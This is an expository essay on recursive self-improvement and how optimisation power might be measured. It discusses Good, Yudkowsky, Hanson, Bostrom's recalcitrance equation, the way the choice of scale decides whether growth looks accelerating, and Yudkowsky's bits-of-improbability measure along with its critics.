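# Measuring optimisation power during recursive self-improvement

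## Recursive self-improvement and the idea of optimisation power

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps to produce a more able AI system, which then does the same. Most people who write about it care about its speed. If each system is a better AI engineer than the one before it, progress might come faster and faster, possibly too fast for companies and governments to deal with the results. This claim assumes that some quantity is growing, but it is not obvious which one. Intelligence is the natural candidate, but researchers do not agree on how to define it, let alone measure it. Some of them talk about *optimisation power* instead, meaning how strongly a system pushes outcomes towards those that rank high in a given preference ordering (a ranking of outcomes from worse to better). Several people have proposed formulas for optimisation power, but none is generally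 accepted.

### From Good to Yudkowsky

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, though some catalogues give 1966). Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) quotes the central passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. He also forecast, in a sentence quoted on the website organism.earth, that such a machine would more probably than not exist within the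 twentieth century.

The argument describes a single step, from one machine to a better one, but an explosion needs the step to repeat many times. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where the first system creates a second, the second a third, and so on. Even endless repetition does not guarantee an explosion, because the steps might shrink. If the first machine gains 10 points on some scale and every later step adds half as much as the one before, the machines keep improving forever, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers supplied a premise to close this gap. His proportionality thesis, quoted in Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The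 thesis needs a scale for both intelligence and design capacity, because "proportionate" has no meaning without them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), gave the idea its present name and much of its present form. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) listed "recursive self-enhancement" among several reasons why AI might pass the human level very quickly, along with extra hardware and the speed of transistors relative to neurons. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002; printed in 2007) used "recursive self-improvement" for an advantage that artificial minds could have over evolved ones. It also described a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and modify itself. Unlike Good's machine, which starts out far above human ability, a seed AI can start out primitive, because Yudkowsky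 argued that any degree of intelligence, once present, becomes a tool for building more. He did not expect the full recursive effect until the system had considerable general intelligence and understanding of its own design.

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued about this with the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts, later collected by their publisher as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The posts put more weight on the rate of improvement. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a bond. An investor who spends the interest collects the same amount every year, but if the investor keeps using the interest to buy more bonds, the sum grows exponentially. In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008) he concluded that a process that is good at developing other processes, once somebody turns it on itself, should either flatline or "FOOM" (his word for a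 sudden runaway), and is very unlikely to produce anything like progress at a human pace.

Yampolskiy reserves the word "recursive" for systems that get better at improving themselves. Plenty of software improves itself without doing this. He gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own source code. It might gain 20 per cent on the first pass, 3 per cent on the second, and nothing after a few more. In his view, buying more memory does not count as recursive, but engineering a faster kind of memory would.

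### Three meanings of the term

By 2026 people were using "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Cunningham surveyed definitions of it and related terms, from Good's paper to publications of June 2026, and found that most of the terms had been used only by the person who coined them. Two researchers at METR, which assesses the risks of the most advanced AI systems, sort the current uses of "recursive self-improvement" into three groups.

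The loosest use of "recursive self-improvement" covers any feedback from AI to AI progress. Ord deliberately adopts this use, including cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. By this standard, recursive self-improvement has already begun, since AI systems have found a more efficient way to multiply matrices and helped to write the code of newer AI systems. Yampolskiy used a stricter standard in 2015. He classed the work of researchers with steadily improving software tools as "indirect" recursive improvement, and doubted that it was self-improvement at all while the researchers themselves stayed the same.

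The METR researchers attribute a stricter use of "recursive self-improvement" to the writer Nathan Lambert, who reserves the term for feedback that produces faster-than-exponential growth. Yampolskiy's definition is similar, because he expects the improvements of a truly recursive system to become more substantial over time.

The remaining use of "recursive self-improvement" concerns who develops the AI. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, whom Cunningham quotes, use the term for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and they add that nobody has achieved this yet. Clark has since called this the "maximalist" version and distinguished it from a "prosaic" one, in which the AI laboratories see a compounding speed-up of their own productivity.

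Full automation and acceleration can each occur without the other. Ord considers a case in which AI makes research ten times faster and changes nothing else. A decade of progress would then take one year, which could be dangerous in itself, but the growth curve would keep its shape and progress would not speed up research any further. Growth could also start to accelerate while human researchers still supervise much of the work.

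Of these meanings, only acceleration requires a measure of growth. A single documented case of AI helping to improve AI shows that some feedback exists. Establishing full automation means finding out whether people still contribute anything essential, which may be difficult but does not require a scale of ability. Establishing acceleration means finding out whether the latest gain was larger than the one before, relative to the level already reached. The METR researchers avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their technical work because of the confusion over its meaning. They ask how strong the feedback is, and whether it is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which the growth rate rises with the level reached while outside inputs such as human labour and computing power stay fixed.

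### Optimisation as hitting a small target

Measuring growth in ability requires a definition of ability. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed scoring a process by how small a target it hits, counted in bits. His example is a Toyota Corolla, which consists of very roughly 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. Almost every other arrangement of those atoms is not a vehicle, and most of the arrangements that do run would serve a driver less well. Shuffling the parts of the air conditioner, for instance, would nearly always stop it working. The arrangements at least as good as the Corolla are therefore a minute fraction of the whole, and its designers found one of them. The Corolla is heavily optimised but not optimal, since better cars are possible. Planning also involves hitting a small target, such as the winning moves among all the legal ones in chess.

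He preferred "optimisation" to "intelligence" for several reasons. The word avoids the dispute over whether machines really think. How much harm or good a system can do depends on how strongly it can steer the world towards outcomes it ranks highly, whatever people call it. The word also covers things that are not minds, such as natural selection, which produces rabbits, and the economy and history of science needed to produce a nuclear power station. Finally, it fits the way people predict strong players. Someone playing the chess computer Deep Blue can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

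Yudkowsky then defines intelligence as *efficient* optimisation, meaning optimisation power divided by the resources used. He recalls a senior AI researcher who suggested measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky thought that using more of these resources should lower the measure, not raise it. By the efficiency standard, evolution is stupid because it needs far more time and material than human engineers, even though it makes butterflies and they cannot. A commenter on the post pointed out that if nobody counts the time, the resources or the number of attempts, the "best" method is usually to try every possibility in turn.

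Nick Bostrom uses "optimisation power" in a second sense in his model of how fast an AI system could improve. There it means the work that goes into making a system more intelligent, which is an input to improvement, whereas Yudkowsky's quantity describes the results a system achieves. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* restates Bostrom's model.

### The mathematical vocabulary

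A toy case is enough to introduce the terms. A program chooses the route for a delivery van, and there are eight routes.

The *outcome space* is the set of results that count as possible, here the eight routes. The scorer has to choose this set. If sending a bicycle courier also counts as a possible result, there are nine outcomes.

A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another. For example, "quicker is better" ranks the eight routes. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, and the gaps between the numbers measure how much better one outcome is than another. If the three quickest routes save 60, 58 and 10 minutes, the second is nearly as good as the first. If they save 60, 12 and 10 minutes, the ordering is the same, but the second is much worse than the first.

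The *baseline distribution* gives the probability of each outcome if the system did not act. With the program switched off, a driver who picks at random takes each route with probability one in eight. A driver who knows the town might find the quickest route half the time on their own, so the program deserves less credit for finding it.

The base-two *logarithm* of a number is how many times 1 must be doubled to reach it. Doubling 1 three times gives eight, so the logarithm of eight is three, and picking out one of eight equally likely routes takes three *bits*. Each extra bit halves the probability of picking the right route by luck. Twenty bits correspond to about one chance in a million, since doubling 1 twenty times gives 1,048,576.

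*Elasticity* is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. If a delivery firm runs one per cent more vans and its deliveries rise by half a per cent, the elasticity is 0.5. If the elasticity stays at 0.5, the firm needs four times as many vans to double its deliveries. An elasticity above one means that output grows by a larger percentage than the input. Much of the debate about accelerating AI progress is about whether a particular elasticity is above or below one.

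### Three shapes of growth

The table follows three quantities that all start at 100 and all reach 110 after one step.

| Step | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 132 |
| 3 | 130 | 133 | 172 |
| 4 | 140 | 146 | 240 |

Linear growth adds the same amount each time, so the percentage gain shrinks, here from 10 per cent to under 8. Exponential growth adds the same percentage each time. In the last column the percentage rises, from 10 to 20, 30 and 40. The bond grows linearly if its owner spends the interest and exponentially if its owner reinvests it. For it to grow as in the last column, the interest rate would have to rise as the investment grew.

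Faster-than-exponential growth does not have to reach infinity in a finite time. Ord points out that a quantity growing by 10, then 20, then 30 per cent, and so on, would stay finite at every date. He contrasts this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which digital researchers double the speed of computers. This doubles the researchers' own speed, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity, since something would break the model first.

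The shape of growth also depends on the scale used to measure it. In the series 2, 4, 16, 256, each number is the square of the one before, so growth is faster than exponential. The base-2 logarithms of those numbers are 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is exponential growth, and taking logarithms again gives 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is linear. All three series could describe the same four machines. Ord gives the real example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the usual Elo scale. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, the one that gives the odds of winning, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. Growth that reaches infinity at a fixed date still does so after taking logarithms, but no finite set of measurements can confirm such growth without strong assumptions about how the curve continues. Merely ranking systems from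 worse to better provides even less information about the shape of growth, because any set of numbers that preserves the order fits the ranking equally well.

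## What a measure must capture when a system improves itself

The best-known equation for recursive self-improvement comes from *Superintelligence*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014. It relates a system's intelligence to the optimisation power that goes into raising it and to the system's *recalcitrance*, Bostrom's word for how strongly a system resists improvement by a given effort. Sebastian Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes it as

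dI/dt = O/R

where I stands for intelligence, O for optimisation power, R for recalcitrance, and dI/dt for the rate at which I changes over time. Optimisation power has Bostrom's sense here, the effort of improving the system, rather than Yudkowsky's sense of steering outcomes.

At first, people supply most of this effort. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, explains what he calls the crossover, the point after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. From then on, a rise in I also raises O, so I rises faster unless R rises too.

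### Solving Bostrom's equation

Assume for simplicity that the system supplies all the effort and that its effort equals its intelligence, so O = I. Let I start at 100 and R at 10. Intelligence initially grows by 100/10 = 10 points a year, and its later growth depends on R.

If R stays at 10, the equation becomes dI/dt = I/10. Intelligence then grows exponentially at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a year, so I = 100e<sup>t/10</sup>. Intelligence doubles every 6.9 years.

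If R falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so that R = 1,000/I, the equation becomes dI/dt = I<sup>2</sup>/1,000. This means that 1/I falls by 1/1,000 every year. Since 1/I starts at 1/100, it reaches zero after ten years, at which point I is infinite. The solution is I = 1,000/(10 − t). The first doubling takes five years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before.

Benthall also considers a case where recalcitrance rises with intelligence, for instance because a system finds the easy improvements first and must search longer for each new one. If R = I/10, the increases in optimisation power and recalcitrance cancel out, and intelligence grows by 10 points every year.

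| Years | R rises with I | R constant | R falls as 1/I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 150 | 165 | 200 |
| 7.5 | 175 | 212 | 400 |
| 9 | 190 | 246 | 1,000 |
| 9.9 | 199 | 269 | 10,000 |

All three columns start with the same intelligence, effort, recalcitrance and growth rate, so even a perfect measurement on the first day could not show which column described a system. A measure has to track how recalcitrance changes as the system improves.

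Bostrom expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall once AI reached roughly human level. According to the reading-group notes, he thought that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware, and that an AI able to read quickly could absorb what people have already written. A commenter on the notes objects that developers would probably have exploited both on the way to human level, and that each works only once. Bostrom also expected diminishing returns from better diets and drugs for people, and eventually from improving emulated brains, according to the notes, so Benthall goes too far in claiming that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. These judgements are all informal, and the notes contain no measured curve for any of them.

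### Is the equation circular?

Benthall had already complained about the equation in a 2014 forum post called *What is optimization power, formally?* He had looked up every index entry for optimisation power in Bostrom's book and found no definition. The closest thing was the equation, which explains optimisation power in terms of recalcitrance and the rate of change. He thought those terms were equally vague and called this an "empty definition". The reading-group notes likewise label the equation "true by definition".

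Intelligence scores alone cannot separate optimisation power from recalcitrance, because many combinations of the two would explain any history of scores. Suppose a score rises from 100 to 110 in a year. An optimisation power of 10 divided by a recalcitrance of 1 would explain the rise, and so would 1,000 divided by 100. If the score rises by only 5 the next year, optimisation power may have halved or recalcitrance may have doubled.

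Public funding for renewable energy in the richer countries jumped around 1980, after an oil crisis, and later fell back. The reading-group notes compare this funding with several indicators of progress in the technology and find surprisingly little relationship, with some indicators following nearly straight lines throughout. The equation could still fit these data if recalcitrance rose and fell with the money, or if research takes years to produce results. Unless someone measures recalcitrance separately, no record of funding and progress can count against the equation.

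Still, a definition of this form can be useful. Physicists define electrical resistance as voltage divided by current. Engineers find this useful because they can measure voltage and current separately, and because the resistance of a metal wire stays nearly the same as the current changes, so one measurement lets them predict many others. To be useful in the same way, Bostrom's equation would need a scale for intelligence, a separate measure of effort, and evidence that recalcitrance follows some stable rule.

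Before the crossover, researcher-hours or money could serve as a rough measure of effort. After it, the AI does most of the work, and a better system gets more done in an hour than its predecessor. Measuring effort then requires knowing how much research a system can do at each level of intelligence. Benthall is therefore right about the equation as Bostrom left it, and fixing it depends on how intelligence converts into research.

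### The proportionality thesis

David Chalmers put forward the proportionality thesis in 2010. In the 2012 version that Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the thesis is that, in a certain class of systems, raising a designer's intelligence by some amount δ also raises the intelligence of the systems it can design by δ.

If each machine improves on its designer by the same δ, growth from one generation to the next is exponential when δ is a percentage and linear when it is a number of points. Suppose a machine at level 100 can design a machine at level 110, which fits either reading. The best machine that the new one can design is then at level 121 if δ is 10 per cent, or 120 if δ is 10 points.

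Neither result gives the yearly growth rate of intelligence, because that also depends on how long each generation takes. Chalmers (2016), in *The Singularity*, a reprint of his original paper, describes a separate "speed explosion" that starts from the regular doubling of computer processing speed. Speed has an objective unit, operations per second. But running a designer faster does not make it better at design, and Chalmers's main argument is about machines that design better, for which he offers no such unit. He also allows that his thesis might fail because more intelligent systems need not be better designers. Checking this would require measuring intelligence and design ability independently.

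### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky prefers to ask about returns. When a system uses cognitive work to produce larger, faster or better-designed minds, he asks how much more cognitive work those minds then do.

His illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of neutrons produced by the fissions that one neutron causes. If k is below one, the reaction dies away. In Chicago k reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. Doubling took that long because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons appear with a delay. With the same k and no delay, doubling would have taken a tenth of a second.

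The number k avoids the trouble with Chalmers's δ because its input and output are both neutrons, which a suitable detector can count. Nobody has found a comparable unit of cognitive work. The reactor also shows that the speed of growth depends on how long each round takes as well as on the return from each round. The same k gave doubling times that differed by a factor of more than a thousand when the rounds differed in length.

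Yudkowsky uses k loosely to sort opinions about AI. People who expect a "fizzle" think k is well below one, because most search problems grow exponentially and performance therefore rises only as the logarithm of the work. An AI that invests work w gets log(w) back, adds this to its investment and gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1,000 and logarithms to base ten, the returns start at 3 and settle at 3.0013. Others put k slightly above one, because the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for a long time and AI would be one more contributor to it. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Robin Hanson, although Hanson predicted that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. Those who expect an explosion argue that people could never reinvest their discoveries in larger brains, faster neurons or better thinking, but an AI could.

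The fizzle calculation adds performance to work in the sum w + log(w), so it assumes that one unit of performance is worth one unit of work. If a unit of performance were worth 1,000 units of work, the returns would climb from 3 to about 3.67 before settling. Growth would still fizzle out, but the total gain depends on this exchange rate, which nobody has measured.

Yudkowsky looked for evidence in history and found mixed results. Intel's research spending grew exponentially, and the power of its chips grew even faster. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Human evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Chess programs need exponentially increasing computing power to make steady gains in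 Elo rating. Yudkowsky concludes that no single law covers all of these cases and that each reflects a different kind of investment. The results also differ because each record measures output in its own unit. Chess returns appear to diminish steeply when measured in Elo points, for example, but when a program's strength is measured by its winning odds, each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies that strength by a constant factor.

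Yudkowsky also discusses whether to trust the visible trend or look for its cause. The futurist Ray Kurzweil once showed him a chart on which computer speeds kept doubling at their historical rate, even after computers had become far more capable than people. Yudkowsky thought that faster engineers should design chips faster. He imagines a critic replying that the number of transistors per chip is a matter of record, whereas nobody can measure the "difficulty" of designing chips. He answers with an extreme case. Minds that ran a million times faster than ours could live through the time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing in 20.9 hours, and it is hard to believe that they would still need 18 months to produce the next generation of chips. This is a good reason not to extend a trend past the point where the researchers themselves change, but it doesn't answer the critic's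 complaint because it provides no way to measure difficulty.

Yudkowsky admits that his own definition of optimisation power has the same weakness. He invented it for other purposes, and he says that the smallness of the target a process hits does not correspond very directly to most of what historians can observe. He suggests using more observable quantities, such as the strength of chess programs as a function of computing power and engineers' hours. He proposes that each side of the debate then write down its assumed curves and state which historical records would refute them. This assumes that people can measure total investment and the resulting output, but not that they can measure intelligence.

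### Hanson's doubt about a single quantity

Hanson doubts that there is any one thing for a system to improve. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he imagined a company called UberTool, which plans to secretly improve a set of tools by using each to improve the others, until it can take over most of the world's industries. They also discuss Douglas Engelbart, a real inventor who came close to this plan. In 1962 he saw that computer tools could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team had working versions of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without becoming dramatically more productive. Hanson's explanation is that a useful tool needs a few key insights and thousands of small ones, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

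Robin Hanson sees intelligence as just the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. He thinks it depends on a large number of separate parts, so improving it means improving thousands of things. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's self-improvement loop was too weak, and that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence, which could bring him closer to Yudkowsky's position.

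Hanson's objection is strong against the idea that one discovery could make a system better at everything, but weaker against measurement, because many separate causes can still add up to one useful number. Hanson measures progress by the growth rate of the world economy, which depends on millions of separate activities. He counts at most three times in history when tools that improved one another caused a large and lasting change in that rate.

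A single number may not adequately describe an AI system's ability. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from Yudkowsky's institute to a critic of Bostrom, concedes that any figure for the overall intelligence of Deep Blue or Google Maps would hide important skills and deficits. Among people, many mental abilities correlate with a single factor, known as g, but the reply says there is no obvious reason to expect an equally informative number for machines.

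*We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends the loose use of words like "intelligence". It gives the example that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than the essayist's grandmother, meaning he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing and wrestling. People understand this without an exact definition of strength, and the essay argues that they can discuss an intelligence explosion without an exact definition of intelligence.

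The comparison works because Tyson wins every event by a wide margin, but a claim about acceleration needs more than a ranking. Suppose three versions of an AI system score 10, 20 and 50 at programming and 10, 20 and 25 at writing. Each version beats the one before at both tasks, so the ranking is the same however the tasks are weighted. With equal weights, the averages are 10, 20 and 37.5, and growth slows from 100 to 87.5 per cent. If programming counts for 90 per cent of the average, the third score is 47.5, and growth speeds up from 100 to 137.5 per cent. Growth speeds up whenever programming counts for more than 60 per cent. A bundle of correlated skills can therefore show that systems are improving without showing whether the rate of improvement is increasing.

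### Acceleration depends on the units

The choice of units can cause the same problem even when measuring a single skill. David Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* breaks a singularity hypothesis into three parts: it specifies a quantity, claims that the quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and claims that this growth will lead to a break in human history. Most of the argument is about growth, but the growth claim has no definite meaning until someone fixes the quantity and its scale.

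Suppose four versions of a system score 10, 20, 30 and 40 on an index y that only ranks them. The table converts y into two other scores that keep the same ranking.

| Version | y | 2<sup>y/10</sup> | 1/(50 − y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 30 | 8 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 40 | 16 | 0.1 |

The columns describe the same systems, but growth differs in each. On the original index, growth is linear, and the percentage gain from one version to the next falls from 100 to 50 to 33. The next column doubles with each version, so growth is exponential. In the last column, the percentage gain rises from 33 to 50 to 100, and a fifth version that scored 50 on the original index would have an infinite value.

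Taking logarithms cannot remove an infinity, but other changes of scale can. For example, in one version of Bostrom's equation, intelligence I becomes infinite after ten years. The score P = 10 − 1,000/I ranks systems in the same order as I, but it rises by exactly one point every year, from 0 at the start to 10 when I becomes infinite.

Changing the scale also reverses the trend in recalcitrance. Suppose engineers can measure effort separately, and it rises from 100 units a year to 1,000 over nine years. On the original scale, recalcitrance falls from 10 to 1, because yearly gains in intelligence grow much faster than effort. On the new scale, one point takes 100 units of effort at the start and 1,000 at the end, so recalcitrance rises tenfold. People can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether AI will become easier or harder to improve, if they have different scales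 in mind.

Real abilities raise the same problem. A commenter on the reading-group notes asks how to compare computers of different power. A computer that calculates twice as many square roots in the same time as another might forecast the weather only a fixed number of days further ahead, or predict the shape of a protein that is only slightly longer. The improvement would then be multiplicative when measured by square roots but additive when measured by forecasts.

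### What could make one scale the right one

Length has a natural scale because laying two equal rods end to end gives twice the length of one, and everyone who accepts this procedure gets the same answer. Speed and computing power also have scales of this kind, but ability has no obvious one, since two average chess players together do not make a player who is twice as good.

One way to imitate the rods is to count equivalent researchers. A system would have a level of 200 if it did as much useful research in a year as 200 people of a stated skill. The units would then mean something outside the index and relate directly to how much a system contributes to further improvement. But 200 researchers may not achieve twice as much as 100, because they duplicate work or wait for the same experiments. The scale would measure the workforce that a system replaces, and a separate measurement would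 have to show how much progress such a workforce makes.

Another option, proposed in a comment on the reading-group notes, is to measure productivity in useful products instead of measuring intelligence. Money provides a common unit for valuing those products, and Hanson's growth rates show that the approach can cover long periods. A reply objects that markets value professional sport highly, though it is no sign of great intellect, and that today's economy may not survive the changes being measured. Prices also depend on scarcity, so if AI made good software almost free to produce, the software's market value could fall while the ability to write it rose.

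MIRI argues that safety researchers should care about the power of autonomous machines to solve practical problems and shape the future. This suggests measuring a system by what it can bring about. Yudkowsky attempts this by measuring optimisation in bits of improbability.

A mathematically precise measure can still track the wrong quantity. Yudkowsky discusses a proposal by Mahoney to define self-improvement as an increase in a system's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that could produce the system. Under this definition, an isolated deterministic system provably improves only as fast as the logarithm of time. This would rule out an intelligence explosion only if doing impressive things required an increase in Kolmogorov complexity, which Yudkowsky thinks is plainly false. A program could redesign itself, solve a hard problem in biology and use the answer to build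 new machines while its Kolmogorov complexity barely increased.

The right scale depends on the question. Testing whether AI progress feeds on itself requires units of research work, while assessing a particular danger requires units that track that danger. Researchers should choose the scale before seeing the results, since some scale will always show an explosion and another steady progress. Certain growth models partly avoid the choice because they test whether the feedback sustains itself, a condition that can be stated without a preferred scale for ability.

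### Six requirements

These arguments suggest six requirements for any proposed measure. Because a ranking alone cannot show acceleration, a measure needs a *justified scale*, meaning a reason, independent of the data, to treat one gap or ratio between scores as larger than another.

The measure should have *no ceiling* within the range that matters. Benthall analyses prediction as a task and points out that no system can calculate better than perfectly or run faster than its hardware allows. Scores that approach such a limit have to flatten out. If three versions of a system answer 50, 90 and 99 per cent of questions correctly, the gains shrink from 40 points to 9, even though the error rate falls by a factor of five and then by a factor of ten. A good measure should let researchers tell whether they have reached a real limit on what any system could do or the top of a test that is too easy.

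A measure should also give *comparable scores across versions*, even when a new version has different goals or can do different things. Optimisation power depends on a preference ordering, so a change of goals changes what counts as success. If a program plans the quickest route for a van and its successor plans the route that uses the least fuel, the successor may do worse on speed even though it is better at planning. If the successor can also send a bicycle courier, the set of possible outcomes has changed too. Yudkowsky argues that a self-modifying AI would usually keep its goals, because changing them would make them harder to achieve. Even if he is right, developers can change the goals, and improvement is meant to extend what the system can do.

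The measure should *separate skill from computing power and circumstances*. Deep Blue ran on about 11.8 billion operations a second and had an Elo rating of around 2,700. Yudkowsky compares it with a later program, Deep Rybka 3, which reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. Rybka's rating was about 500 points higher, but it also needed only a fifth of the computing power, so its software had improved by more than the ratings show. Circumstances include help from the rest of the world. The reading-group notes give the example of Google making its search engine 10 per cent faster. If its staff spend half a per cent of their time searching, they save 0.05 per cent of their working hours, and Google's next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Almost all of Google's progress would still come from other sources. Similarly, an AI project could grow quickly mainly because outsiders supply better chips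 and ideas, and counting all of this growth as self-improvement would greatly exaggerate the feedback.

*Generality* matters because a narrow score can rise without any effect on a system's ability to improve AI. Deep Blue could have become much better at chess and remained useless as an engineer. But full generality may be unnecessary. Benthall notes that an intelligence explosion requires only the abilities needed to raise intelligence, and Yudkowsky agrees that an AI could be excellent at computer science and poor at manipulating people. A measure of acceleration should therefore cover all the work that AI research involves, including choosing what to study, though a measure of danger may need to cover more.

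Finally, people should be able to *read the measure while growth is under way*. Fermi's team withdrew the control rod a few inches at a time and watched the neutron level settle before each new step. They could do this because their instruments responded much faster than the reaction grew. Bostrom distinguishes takeoffs that last minutes to days, months to years, and decades to centuries. A measure that takes a year to calculate would be useful only for the slowest of these. A formula that requires a list of every possible outcome, or the best possible result, has the same problem if nobody can obtain them in time. Capability indices and time horizons are easy to read soon after a model appears, but they still have to meet the other five requirements.

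## Scoring an outcome by how improbable it was

Yudkowsky proposed scoring a system by how unlikely its results would have been without it. He sketched the idea in *Optimization* in September 2008 and detailed it a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power*. The score is measured in bits, so it seems to offer the justified scale that a ranking lacks. Critics soon found that a trivial program could get the maximum score, and that a system could keep improving while its score stayed the same.

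### The definition

The calculation needs the system's preference ordering and a baseline distribution over the possible outcomes. Once the system has produced an outcome x, the scorer lists every outcome that ranks at least as high as x and adds up their baseline probabilities. The score is the base-two logarithm of one over this total:

bits = log<sub>2</sub>(1 / P(x or better))

If all outcomes are equally likely, the scorer only has to count them. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the probabilities are usually tiny. For example, someone who shuffled a book's letters at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

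The mathematician Stuart Armstrong, who criticised the measure in 2012, used an example with eight equally likely outcomes, ranked from X0 (the worst) to X7 (the best). A system that produces X6 scores 2 bits, because a random draw would do at least as well, by producing X6 or X7, a quarter of the time. The table gives the score for every outcome.

| Outcome | Number at least as good | Baseline probability | Bits |
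|---|---|---|---|
| X0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| X1 | 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| X2 | 6 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| X3 | 5 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| X4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| X5 | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| X6 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| X7 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |

A program that picks at random scores 1.09 bits here on average because some of its picks happen to be good, so small scores show very little. Large scores are stronger evidence of optimisation, since random picking reaches 20 bits only about once in a million attempts. Yudkowsky concludes that highly optimised outcomes are strong evidence for the presence of an optimiser. A commenter on his post replied that this depends on what optimisers usually achieve. If every optimiser that might be involved would score at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though random picking does this well only once in 1,024 attempts.

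The scorer also has to know what the system prefers. A mind that wanted the exact sequence of heads and tails produced by thirty coin flips would score 30 bits for it. If the scorer chose the preference after seeing the result, every result would get the maximum score. Yudkowsky's safeguard is to credit a system with a goal only if describing the goal, and how well the system pursues it, shortens the overall description of events.

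### What an extra bit is worth

Each extra bit doubles the number of random tries needed on average. A 10-bit result takes about a thousand tries and a 30-bit result about a billion.

Bits also add up across independent problems. Suppose a system faces two copies of Armstrong's example and gets X6 in the first (2 bits) and X7 in the second (3 bits). The chance of doing at least as well on both by luck is 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, which gives 5 bits. The scores add exactly only if a pair of results must do at least as well on each problem to count. If only total utility matters, with X7 worth 7 points, X6 worth 6 and so on, the reverse result (X7 in the first and X6 in the second) would be just as good. Three of the 64 possible pairs would then qualify instead of two, and the score would be 4.4 bits.

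Because bits add up, a machine that solves the same puzzle twice gets double the score, even though it is no better at solving puzzles. The total measures how much optimising a system has done. Measuring its ability would require averaging over many attempts. Yudkowsky draws a related distinction between the programmers of Deep Blue, who had to do their work only once, and the chess computer itself, which has to optimise in every game.

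The additivity of bits is a reason, independent of any data, to treat them as a scale. But the number of random tries needed to match an outcome is an equally natural measure. If three successive versions of a system score 10, 20 and 30 bits, growth is linear in bits but exponential in tries, so whether progress is accelerating depends on which measure is used.

### Exhaustive search

Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on Yudkowsky's posts, objected that exhaustive search usually wins if nobody counts the resources used. A program that tries every option and keeps the best one always finds the top-ranked outcome, so no cleverer program can score higher. Computer scientists call this method brute force. Yampolskiy (2011) thinks people underappreciate that it is the easiest method to discover and write, yet gives exact answers to very hard problems. It is also extremely inefficient, and usually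 impractical for hard problems unless they are small.

Tyler repeated the objection in 2012, when Armstrong asked in *How to measure optimisation power* whether anyone had an agreed definition. Armstrong answered that the measure scores what a system actually achieves. If an AI will be destroyed unless it produces something within a year, and it spends the whole year searching, it scores zero. Tyler largely accepted this but pointed out that somebody still has to specify the limits, because exhaustive search gets a different score over ten minutes than over ten years. Armstrong proposed scoring the whole system, including its code, hardware and power supply, which means an algorithm on its own has no score.

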